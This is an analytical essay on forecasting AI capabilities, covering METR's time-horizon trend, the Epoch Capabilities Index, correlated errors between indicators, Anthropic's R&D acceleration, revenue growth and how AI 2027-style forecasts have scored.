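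The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it lies far from the two ranges of task length used to estimate it. If the October success rate for the longer tasks were 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 13 minutes and would hardly have grown since March. If the rate were 34%, the horizon would be 20 minutes and its doubling time about ten months. Naam's estimate of the horizon's length is better supported because it used success rates for more task lengths, but a growth rate measured over four months is bound to be uncertain.

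### What the gap consists of

A small share of impossible tasks affects the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. Suppose 10% of requests fail however capable the agent is, because the instructions make no sense or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed on 89% of the rest. On a curve as flat as October's, this divides the 80% horizon by nearly three, but the 50% horizon by only 1.4. If 20% of requests are impossible, the agent can never get past 80%, even on the shortest tasks. Naam corrects for this, but the result depends on how many requests are impossible.

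Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. When the classifier mistakes some long tasks for short ones and some short tasks for long ones, success appears to depend less on task length than it actually does. This flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

The two sets of human times also come from different people, since an OpenAI researcher may already know code that METR's newcomers would have to learn. Naam allows for a tenfold expert advantage, which would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold. The smaller gap is weaker evidence that AI is getting worse at real work relative to the benchmark. But someone forecasting what AI will do for experts still has to include the factor of ten when converting METR's hours to experts' hours.

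The effect of researchers' task choices is harder to judge. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, according to the Russian report. If researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, the success rates understate how fast the agents improved. Researchers may also avoid delegating work that would certainly fail, which would make the success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of research tasks.

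These data may also overstate success. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct, much as METR found in its 18 software tasks.

OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on the tasks employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite, Newsroom America reports, though people disagree about how to interpret this gap. The agents can still be useful despite a low success rate. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

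### A fixed gap or a growing one

Whether Naam's gap invalidates a forecast depends on how the gap changes over time. If real work and METR's test have the same doubling time, a 33-fold gap stays at log₂ 33, or 5.0 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work reaches any given horizon 18 months after the benchmark does. Google's 41-fold gap would mean a delay of 19 months. Naam similarly notes that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings.

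If real work has a longer doubling time, the gap keeps growing. Let *G*₀ be the gap today, *D*_b the doubling time on the benchmark and *D*_r the one in real work. After time *t*, the gap is

$$G(t) = G_0 \cdot 2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{D_b} - \frac{1}{D_r}\right)}$$

When the two doubling times are equal, the exponent is zero and the gap stays at *G*₀. When *D*_r is longer, the gap grows exponentially. The table starts from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026 and keeps the benchmark's doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, the benchmark's own 80% horizon would reach a working month in January 2028.

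| Doubling time in real work | Gap in October 2028 | Real work reaches a working month, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | July 2029 |
| 5 months | 120-fold | August 2030 |
| 18 months | 1,300-fold | September 2040 |

Even if Naam's level is exactly right, a forecast could therefore be either 18 months or more than 12 years late. He argues that the gap is growing every month. OpenAI's 80% rates support this claim but are very fragile, and the more stable 50% rates point to something close to the middle row.

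The 50% horizons don't settle whether the gap with the benchmark grew. In March, the 12 hours METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 times OpenAI's implied 51 minutes. In October, Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models was 14 to 18 times the implied 2 hours and 13 minutes, if his estimate refers to 50% success. On those figures, the gap hardly changed. But OpenAI's researchers presumably weren't using Anthropic's model in March. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had a horizon about half as long, and if the March comparison uses that model, the gap at least doubled.

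For now, a forecast about unsupervised research work should include a delay of at least a year and a half and allow for slower improvement. The evidence comes from two AI companies, so it doesn't establish a specific delay for law or accounting. Kwa and Cheng's results suggest that other kinds of work can lag by a similar amount while improving at the same rate, though driving is an exception.

OpenAI could narrow the dispute by giving its March model the tasks that its researchers delegated in October. If the model did much worse on October's tasks than it had on March's, that would suggest researchers had been delegating harder work and the true slope was steeper than the published rates imply. If it did about as well, it would be much harder to attribute the slow growth at 80% to harder tasks.

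## Whether several indicators are safer than one

A forecaster can check METR's graph against other measures of progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They think combining several imperfect signals matters more than any single definitive metric, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens a forecast. By the same logic, trend lines that point to very different dates are a warning that at least one of them is misleading.

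The review applies this to the arrival of AGI. Forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, but they still differ. Those from markets and computing-power models fall in the 2030s, while the median in the latest large survey was 2047, partly because the survey used a more demanding definition. The methods are also less independent than they look, since the people who answer surveys and bet in markets read much of the same news.

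### What agreement is worth

Suppose *k* indicators each estimate the same quantity, such as the date when AI can do a month's work. The error of each has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of the estimates then has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

This comes from adding up *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *k*². The table shows how much the variance falls compared with using one indicator:

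| Number of indicators | ρ = 0 (independent errors) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| no limit | 100% | 50% | 20% |

If one indicator gives a date with a standard error of six months, averaging three independent indicators with the same standard error reduces it to 3.5 months. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three reduces it only to 5.6 months, and adding more such indicators can't reduce it below 5.4.

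The correlation that matters is between the indicators' errors. Two thermometers on the same wall rise and fall together, and that is no reason to distrust them. But if the factory printed both scales two degrees too high, reading the second thermometer doesn't reveal the error. Nobody has measured this correlation, ρ, for indicators of AI progress, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

Shared errors also make agreement between indicators a misleading sign of accuracy. When ρ is 0.8, the typical spread between the indicators is only about 45% of σ, the typical error in each. Estimating the standard error of a three-indicator average from that spread, as if the errors were independent, would give about a quarter of σ, when the true value is 93% of σ.

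A noisier indicator can improve an estimate more than another indicator like the first, if its errors have a different source. Adding one independent indicator with twice the variance of the first, and giving it half the first one's weight, cuts the variance of the estimate by a third. Adding any number of indicators as noisy as the first would cut it by less if their errors all had a correlation of 0.8 with each other and with the first one's.

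### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The obvious second indicator is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's tasks, but treats each whole benchmark as one exam question. The expected score *s* of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit below scores 27%, and one two units above scores 88%. Epoch AI works backwards from the scores to find the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that fit best.

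The index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, but the overlaps let Epoch AI place them all on one scale. Combining benchmarks protects the index from some of the problems with METR's graph. When models saturate one benchmark, their scores on harder ones can still differ, and one lucky result or a few flawed tasks matter less.

The drawback is that the index's units have no meaning outside it. Someone can picture an eight-hour task, but not an ECI of 150. Epoch AI chose the zero point and the size of a unit for convenience, and when it changed them, GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150. A forecaster who extends the index's trend still has to convert the result into something that matters. Naam describes one rule of thumb, in which about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Using it makes the forecast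 depend on METR's tasks again, including any errors in them.

Both measures show faster progress since 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI of the best available models rose at one steady rate until mid-to-late 2024 and about twice as fast afterwards. The change came around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold a year. That is 1.6 doublings a year, then 3.3, so the line on METR's logarithmic graph also became about twice as steep. If Naam's rule of thumb held for the 50% horizon too, those rates would correspond to about 8 and 17 ECI points a year.

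### Two measures, possibly one artefact

This may be weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two measures may share a distortion, as Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026. He notes that neither has a natural scale. Plotted over time, the ECI appears to improve steadily and the time horizon appears to explode, but both mostly reflect how many test questions the models get right. On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points in the total score.

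If ability were proportional to METR's corrected time horizon, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Most people would reject that conclusion, so they already treat ability as something closer to the logarithm of the horizon. Lewis suggests that human task times grow exponentially with difficulty, which would partly explain the exponential trend in horizons.

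Lewis explains the 2024 acceleration by a change in the tests. Many new benchmarks entered the ECI from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. He found that the newer benchmarks separate weaker from stronger models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Epoch AI's formula can account for this only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, shifted or stretched. If the shapes differ, a change in the benchmarks can appear in the fit as a change in the models.

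METR's suite similarly joins different sets of tasks. Its shortest tasks come from a separate set of single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Progress sped up at about the time models had completed the short set.

Long tasks should show larger differences between models because they consist of many steps. If a model's chance of getting each step right improves from 95% to 97%, its success rate rises by only two percentage points on single-step tasks, but from 36% to 54% on tasks that require 20 correct steps in a row. Steady improvement on individual steps would therefore look like a sudden acceleration once the test moved on to long tasks.

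Lewis thinks the evidence is far from conclusive. WeirdML, a benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration, as his explanation predicts. But a version of the index based only on mathematics does show acceleration, though he thinks it may be smaller.

The breakdown by company counts partly against Lewis. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025. A distortion that affected all models alike should have appeared in both companies' results at about the same time. But Lewis also suggests that the index tilted towards reasoning, and that tilt would favour whichever company had reasoning models first.

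Even if he is right, METR's graph won't necessarily return to its old slope. Models can already do the short tasks, so the steeper slope may be the right one for predicting their results on the longer tasks. The acceleration would then be little evidence of whether AI research itself had sped up.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, used much more than test scores. Anthropic provided data on training methods, computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, shared internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and gave about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company also had three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October.

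The main number that METR could publish nevertheless came from benchmarks. Anthropic keeps AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's public index, the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is close to METR's overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Because AECI is a version of the ECI, the two probably share many of their errors.

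The estimate also depends on the comparison. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4 by a different method, which Luisa Rodriguez describes in an episode of her podcast for 80,000 Hours. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Without that jump, the rest of the line is less steep.

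Going from a time horizon of one working month to one working year takes 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. If the horizon keeps pace with the index, it takes 8 months when progress is 1.9 times as fast and 11 months when it is 1.4 times as fast.

nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. If OpenAI's models doubled their pace in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in 2025, the best available models have not doubled their pace twice. Anthropic may just have learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. The change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when such agents were still poor. METR's own view leaves room for this, since it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

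The inside evidence was most useful for finding the cause, because test scores can show that a trend got steeper but not why. METR could check that training runs had not been growing faster than before. Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them accounted for how long it lasted. The timing was also consistent with Claude being the cause, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code for hours by itself.

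Computing power has another role, which the comparison of training runs doesn't cover. Researchers also need it for the experiments that test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

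$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is computing power for research. If AI doubles effective labour, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power for research, the pace rises by a further factor of 1.37, to twice the original. AI then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and applying the 55% share to that estimate would reduce AI's contribution to 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that the AI share falls below half.

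His argument does not dismiss METR's work in general. He had expected an earlier check against public data to cast doubt on the acceleration, but it convinced him that the acceleration was real. His argument also fits Imas and Garicano's analysis of rising inputs, which, as Naam presents it, does not settle how much of the gain came from AI.

Two indicators can diverge because one is wrong or because they measure different things. The formula may also explain part of a large disagreement between two indicators at Anthropic. Employees guessed that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the index rose only about twice as fast. Under the formula, 12 times as much labour with no extra computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 3.9. Exaggeration in informal polls may account for most of the remaining gap.

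METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, made this point in reply to Ord, whose objection was only about the published scores. According to Rodriguez, METR took the twofold figure more seriously because of the redacted evidence. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

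METR says the hidden evidence points the same way as the test scores, but outsiders can't estimate how far the errors in the two overlap. METR's statement has some value, because METR saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but it is worth less than a second measurement that others could repeat.

This uncertainty mattered in practice because Anthropic had set a threshold, two years of progress in one year, at which it planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place. Its August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. An index this noisy can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic has since stated in a filing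 for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

### Revenue, adoption and finished work

Economic data have different kinds of error. Revenue is measured in dollars, a unit that doesn't change when someone releases a harder mathematics test. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Its doubling time therefore fell from about 218 days to 163 and then 122.

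Like the capability trends, revenue has grown exponentially and its growth has sped up, though most of the acceleration came later. Its doubling time is similar to METR's doubling times, which are between 89 and 196 days, but this is partly luck, because customers could double their spending each time AI became slightly more useful, or only after it became ten times as useful.

Much of the acceleration may come from adding the companies together. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its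 pace once it earns most of the revenue.

Revenue is not fully independent of the other measures either. It pays for the computing power that improves the next models, so a fall in revenue would eventually slow progress on the benchmarks too. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists computing power, staff, data and capital as inputs whose rapid growth lies behind METR's trend, and notes that such growth becomes exponentially harder to sustain. If investors lost patience, several indicators that had agreed for years could slow at the same time.

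The share of firms using AI is harder to compare with a time horizon. It can't exceed 100%, so if a quarter of firms use AI, the share can double only twice more. Slower growth in adoption would therefore be weak evidence that AI had stopped improving. The share also counts a firm that uses a chatbot once a week the same as one that has AI do half its programming.

Measures of finished work have lagged the most. METR's first trial with programmers found that AI slowed them down, and its second found a modest, uncertain speed-up, while the best time horizon grew about fivefold over the same period. Inside OpenAI, the 80% time horizon on real tasks barely changed between March and October 2026. Lewis notes that effects on employment remain hard to see, even though revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially.

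He also gives an example in the other direction. Coding agents changed the way many programmers work, but METR's line stayed on its existing trend through that period, so a forecaster watching only the graph would have missed the change.

A delay between capability and output could mean that firms need time to reorganise their work, or that benchmarks exaggerate progress. If firms are just slow, their output should keep rising for some time after the benchmarks level off, as they learn to use the models they already have. If the benchmarks exaggerate progress, output should stay low even after firms have had years to adapt.

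## Forecasts built on the trend and how they have scored

To predict when an event will happen, a forecaster has to combine a trend with several other assumptions, such as how capable AI must be for the event to occur. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most detailed forecast of this kind and has revised its dates often enough to show which assumptions are weakest.

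*AI 2027*, the project's best-known work, is a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Scott Alexander later defended trend lines in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, so that defence comes from someone involved in the forecasting.

In a note added in November 2025, the authors explain that they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median when a delay could be very long. If a building project will most likely finish in its second year but might take thirty, the chance that it finishes after year two can still be more than half.

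The authors have also said that they formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published its graph, so the date in the title didn't come from the graph. But the timelines model they published with the scenario did use METR's time horizons, and so did its successors over the next year.

### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one. The forecast starts from the best current time horizon and the current doubling time. It also depends on assumptions about whether later doublings will come faster or slower and how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs. It then allows for AI systems speeding up the research that improves them.

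The newer versions of the model measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements. If effective compute grows steadily, this gives the same result as measuring progress in months. If we leave out the feedback from AI research, the wait is the total length of the doublings still needed, each *g* times as long as the one before. Growth is superexponential if *g* is below 1.

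In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at four months. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The table uses his doubling time and starts from an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026, roughly what METR had measured for Opus 4.6. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

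| Each doubling, compared with the one before | Reaches one working year | Reaches three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| 5% shorter | December 2028 | April 2029 |
| the same length | October 2029 | April 2030 |
| 5% longer | October 2030 | September 2031 |
| 10% longer | March 2032 | October 2033 |

Changing *g* from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the forecast date for a time horizon of one working year by almost four years, and nobody can measure *g* well. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (*g* = 0.9), progress after two doublings is only 12 days ahead of a trend with a constant doubling time. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extended more than a full doubling in each direction, so a 12-day lead is too small to detect.

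Thomas Kwa made the same point in his January 2026 note for METR. He wrote that this parameter, named the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" in the model, can by itself move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. His range is wider than the table's, partly because a full model also accounts for slower growth in computing power later on. Kwa does think there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, since AGI would have an infinite time horizon. But that argument doesn't establish when the curve should start to steepen, or by how much.

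He also doubts anyone can say what a very long horizon means. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's work on a three-year project if it gets a manager's usual feedback, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a human, so they can't show which is right.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal sharply criticized the original model in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The model was fairly simple, at about 300 lines of code, and gave a lot of weight to a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. titotal (2025) objected that such a curve largely determines the answer in advance, and that it fitted METR's past results badly.

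The first objection is serious, because a forecast with shrinking doubling times depends little on its main measurement, the starting horizon. Suppose the starting horizon in the table were a thousand times shorter, under four seconds instead of an hour. If every doubling took the same time, the date for one working year would be 40 months later. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the date would be only eight months later, because that curve reaches infinity 40 months after the start whatever the starting horizon is.

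This shows that the early dates came from the assumption about the shape of growth, which needed separate justification. Growth could still be superexponential.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, checked titotal's draft for errors. He had already released an updated model on 8 June, but titotal thought it met only some of the objections, and not most of them. The authors generally argued that publishing even a flawed model shows readers where the dates come from and lets others improve on it. That worked to some extent here, since titotal could find the problem only because the code was public.

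At the end of 2025, the project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which still depended heavily on how difficult successive doublings would be, as Kwa's range shows. By August 2026, its developers listed "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also thought disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions.

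They now preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

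The new method replaces an uncertain time-horizon threshold and curve with a required uplift that is less of a guess, but its starting point, the current uplift, is hard to estimate. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from METR's follow-up trial with programmers as roughly a lower bound, which would push the date back to spring 2030.

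A third method used AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and knew the other methods' results.

### The medians through 2026

The table shows how the three authors' medians have changed, with the 10th to 90th percentile ranges in brackets. The second milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is more demanding than an Automated Coder. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

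| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | – | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | – | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | – | about 2030 |
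| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

All the recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down.

Before these revisions, the authors had instead moved their dates later. Some newspapers reported that the dates they gave at the end of 2025, which were later than those in *AI 2027*, were a retreat. In a January 2026 post, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the authors replied that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027.

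The April revision closely followed METR's release of an enlarged test and its measurements of several new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland chose 4.5. Kokotajlo's median moved more than a year earlier in three months. A large part of that shift came from the new doubling time and a lower threshold, both his own judgements about the same graph.

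METR's assessment of Anthropic then caused most of the November revision. METR had credited AI with about 80% of a twofold acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is consistent with taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

The result was very unlikely under the authors' own model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%. The unlikely outcome may simply have happened, or METR's estimate may be too high. If the total speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the part due to AI would be only about 1.23. But the authors accepted the central estimate and concluded that something in the model was wrong, though they couldn't establish what.

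They then used several quick methods to get new dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher. One draws a straight line through the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its ability to pick ideas worth testing) and gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertain parameters. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the old model and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

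That last method deserves the least trust. The futures it keeps come from a model that gave the observed result a very low probability, so they are necessarily the model's most extreme ones. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later.

None of the new methods directly extends METR's time horizons. The project that had called METR's graph the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI now mainly uses measures of research speed. For those, it relies heavily on one company's staff and one partly redacted assessment.

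Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that earlier dates were warranted but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who treat METR's report as a shock, but it isn't unreasonable to wait for an outside check on a company's claims about itself.

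### The scenario's own grades

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to its predicted pace. In February, progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

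At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from December 2027 to May 2029 instead of from January to December 2027. The original dates are 21 to 32 months after publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months. The authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause a further delay, before counting any help from AI.

The grade depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 58 to 66%, while averaging across individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The overall figure rose to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August as more data came in.

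Those averages hid large differences. In February, the AI companies' revenue stood at about 80% of the prediction and later overtook it. The speed-up of AI research, which drives everything that happens in the scenario after 2026, stood at only 17% by the authors' own estimate. Nine months later, they calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. The change may partly reflect real acceleration, but some must come from replacing their rough estimate with METR's. The average grade of 65% in February gave very little information about the quantity that mattered most for the later dates.

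Of the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025, the one closest to METR's graph was the least accurate. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the superexponential line on an *AI 2027* graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in November, about three doublings short. Another commenter noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August, when the best system was at 75%.

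### Forecasts of the horizon itself

A few people have forecast METR's metric directly, and these forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of when an Automated Coder will arrive. The outcome used here for late 2026 is 40 hours, based on the horizon of about a working week that Faisal reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra. That horizon was measured on the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November, so it differs slightly from what the forecasters were predicting. Three of the forecasts also don't resolve until the end of December.

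| Forecast | Made | Predicted horizon | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run line, doubling every 7 months | March 2025 | 8 hours in November 2026 | about 40 hours | 2.3 too low |
| Ryan Greenblatt's fast case | before August 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (GPT-5) | 1.8 too high |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential line | April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 3.2 too high |
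| Long-run trend, as Ajeya Cotra calculated it | January 2026 | just under 20 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | at least 1 too low |
| Cotra's median | January 2026 | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: 15 to 40) | about 40 hours in November | 0.7 too low |
| Cotra's revision | March 2026 | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November | at least 1.3 too high so far |

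Greenblatt's row, eight hours by August, is what very fast progress in 2025 might have looked like, not his median forecast. He had thought there were reasonably good arguments for such progress as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps, and that AGI before 2029 now seemed substantially less likely.

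He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer history. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* notes that the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to roughly the old rate. If the 135-day doubling time had continued from GPT-5's published horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the best horizon in November 2026 would have been 26 hours, which was too low. In January 2026 METR revised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, and starting from that figure gives 40 hours, which was exactly right.

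Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 is the best documented. She set her median slightly above the long-run trend because the recent doubling time might be shorter, and this brought her closer to the outcome than the trend alone. The reported 40 hours was her 80th percentile, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five.

Her range was still too narrow. It ran from 15 to 40 hours, or 1.4 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings on a bell curve. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings from measurement error alone. Even if she had known the true horizon in advance, she would have needed a wider range to forecast the number METR would publish.

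Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she revised her guess to over 100 hours, which has less than a 1% chance under the same bell curve. She changed it because of a new model, Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. She had also seen agents write a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

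So far her January median looks more accurate than her revision. To reach 100 hours by the end of the year, the horizon would have to double 1.3 more times in the last six weeks, which would take about five months at the reported rate. She may have been right about how much AI improved in early 2026 but wrong to think that METR's kind of task would reflect all of that improvement.

### Plain extrapolation against judgement

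It would be convenient to conclude from the table that plain extrapolation is safer than judgement, or the reverse. But "plain extrapolation" isn't a single forecast. Suppose someone in January 2026 had started from Claude Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and used one of METR's three doubling times:

| Doubling time | Early September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 15 hours | 19 hours |
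| 131 days (models since 2023) | 24 hours | 36 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 48 hours | 89 hours |

Measured at the date of METR's update, the middle line was almost exactly right. But METR plots models by release date, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. If Astra's horizon was already a full working week then, the middle line was too low and the fastest line was closest. The slowest line, which draws on the longest history, was too low in both columns.

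The choice of which years to fit therefore mattered more than the choice between extrapolating a trend and relying on judgment. Cotra compromised between the slow and fast trends. Her forecast of 24 hours was a little above the slow trend, and a higher forecast would have been more accurate.

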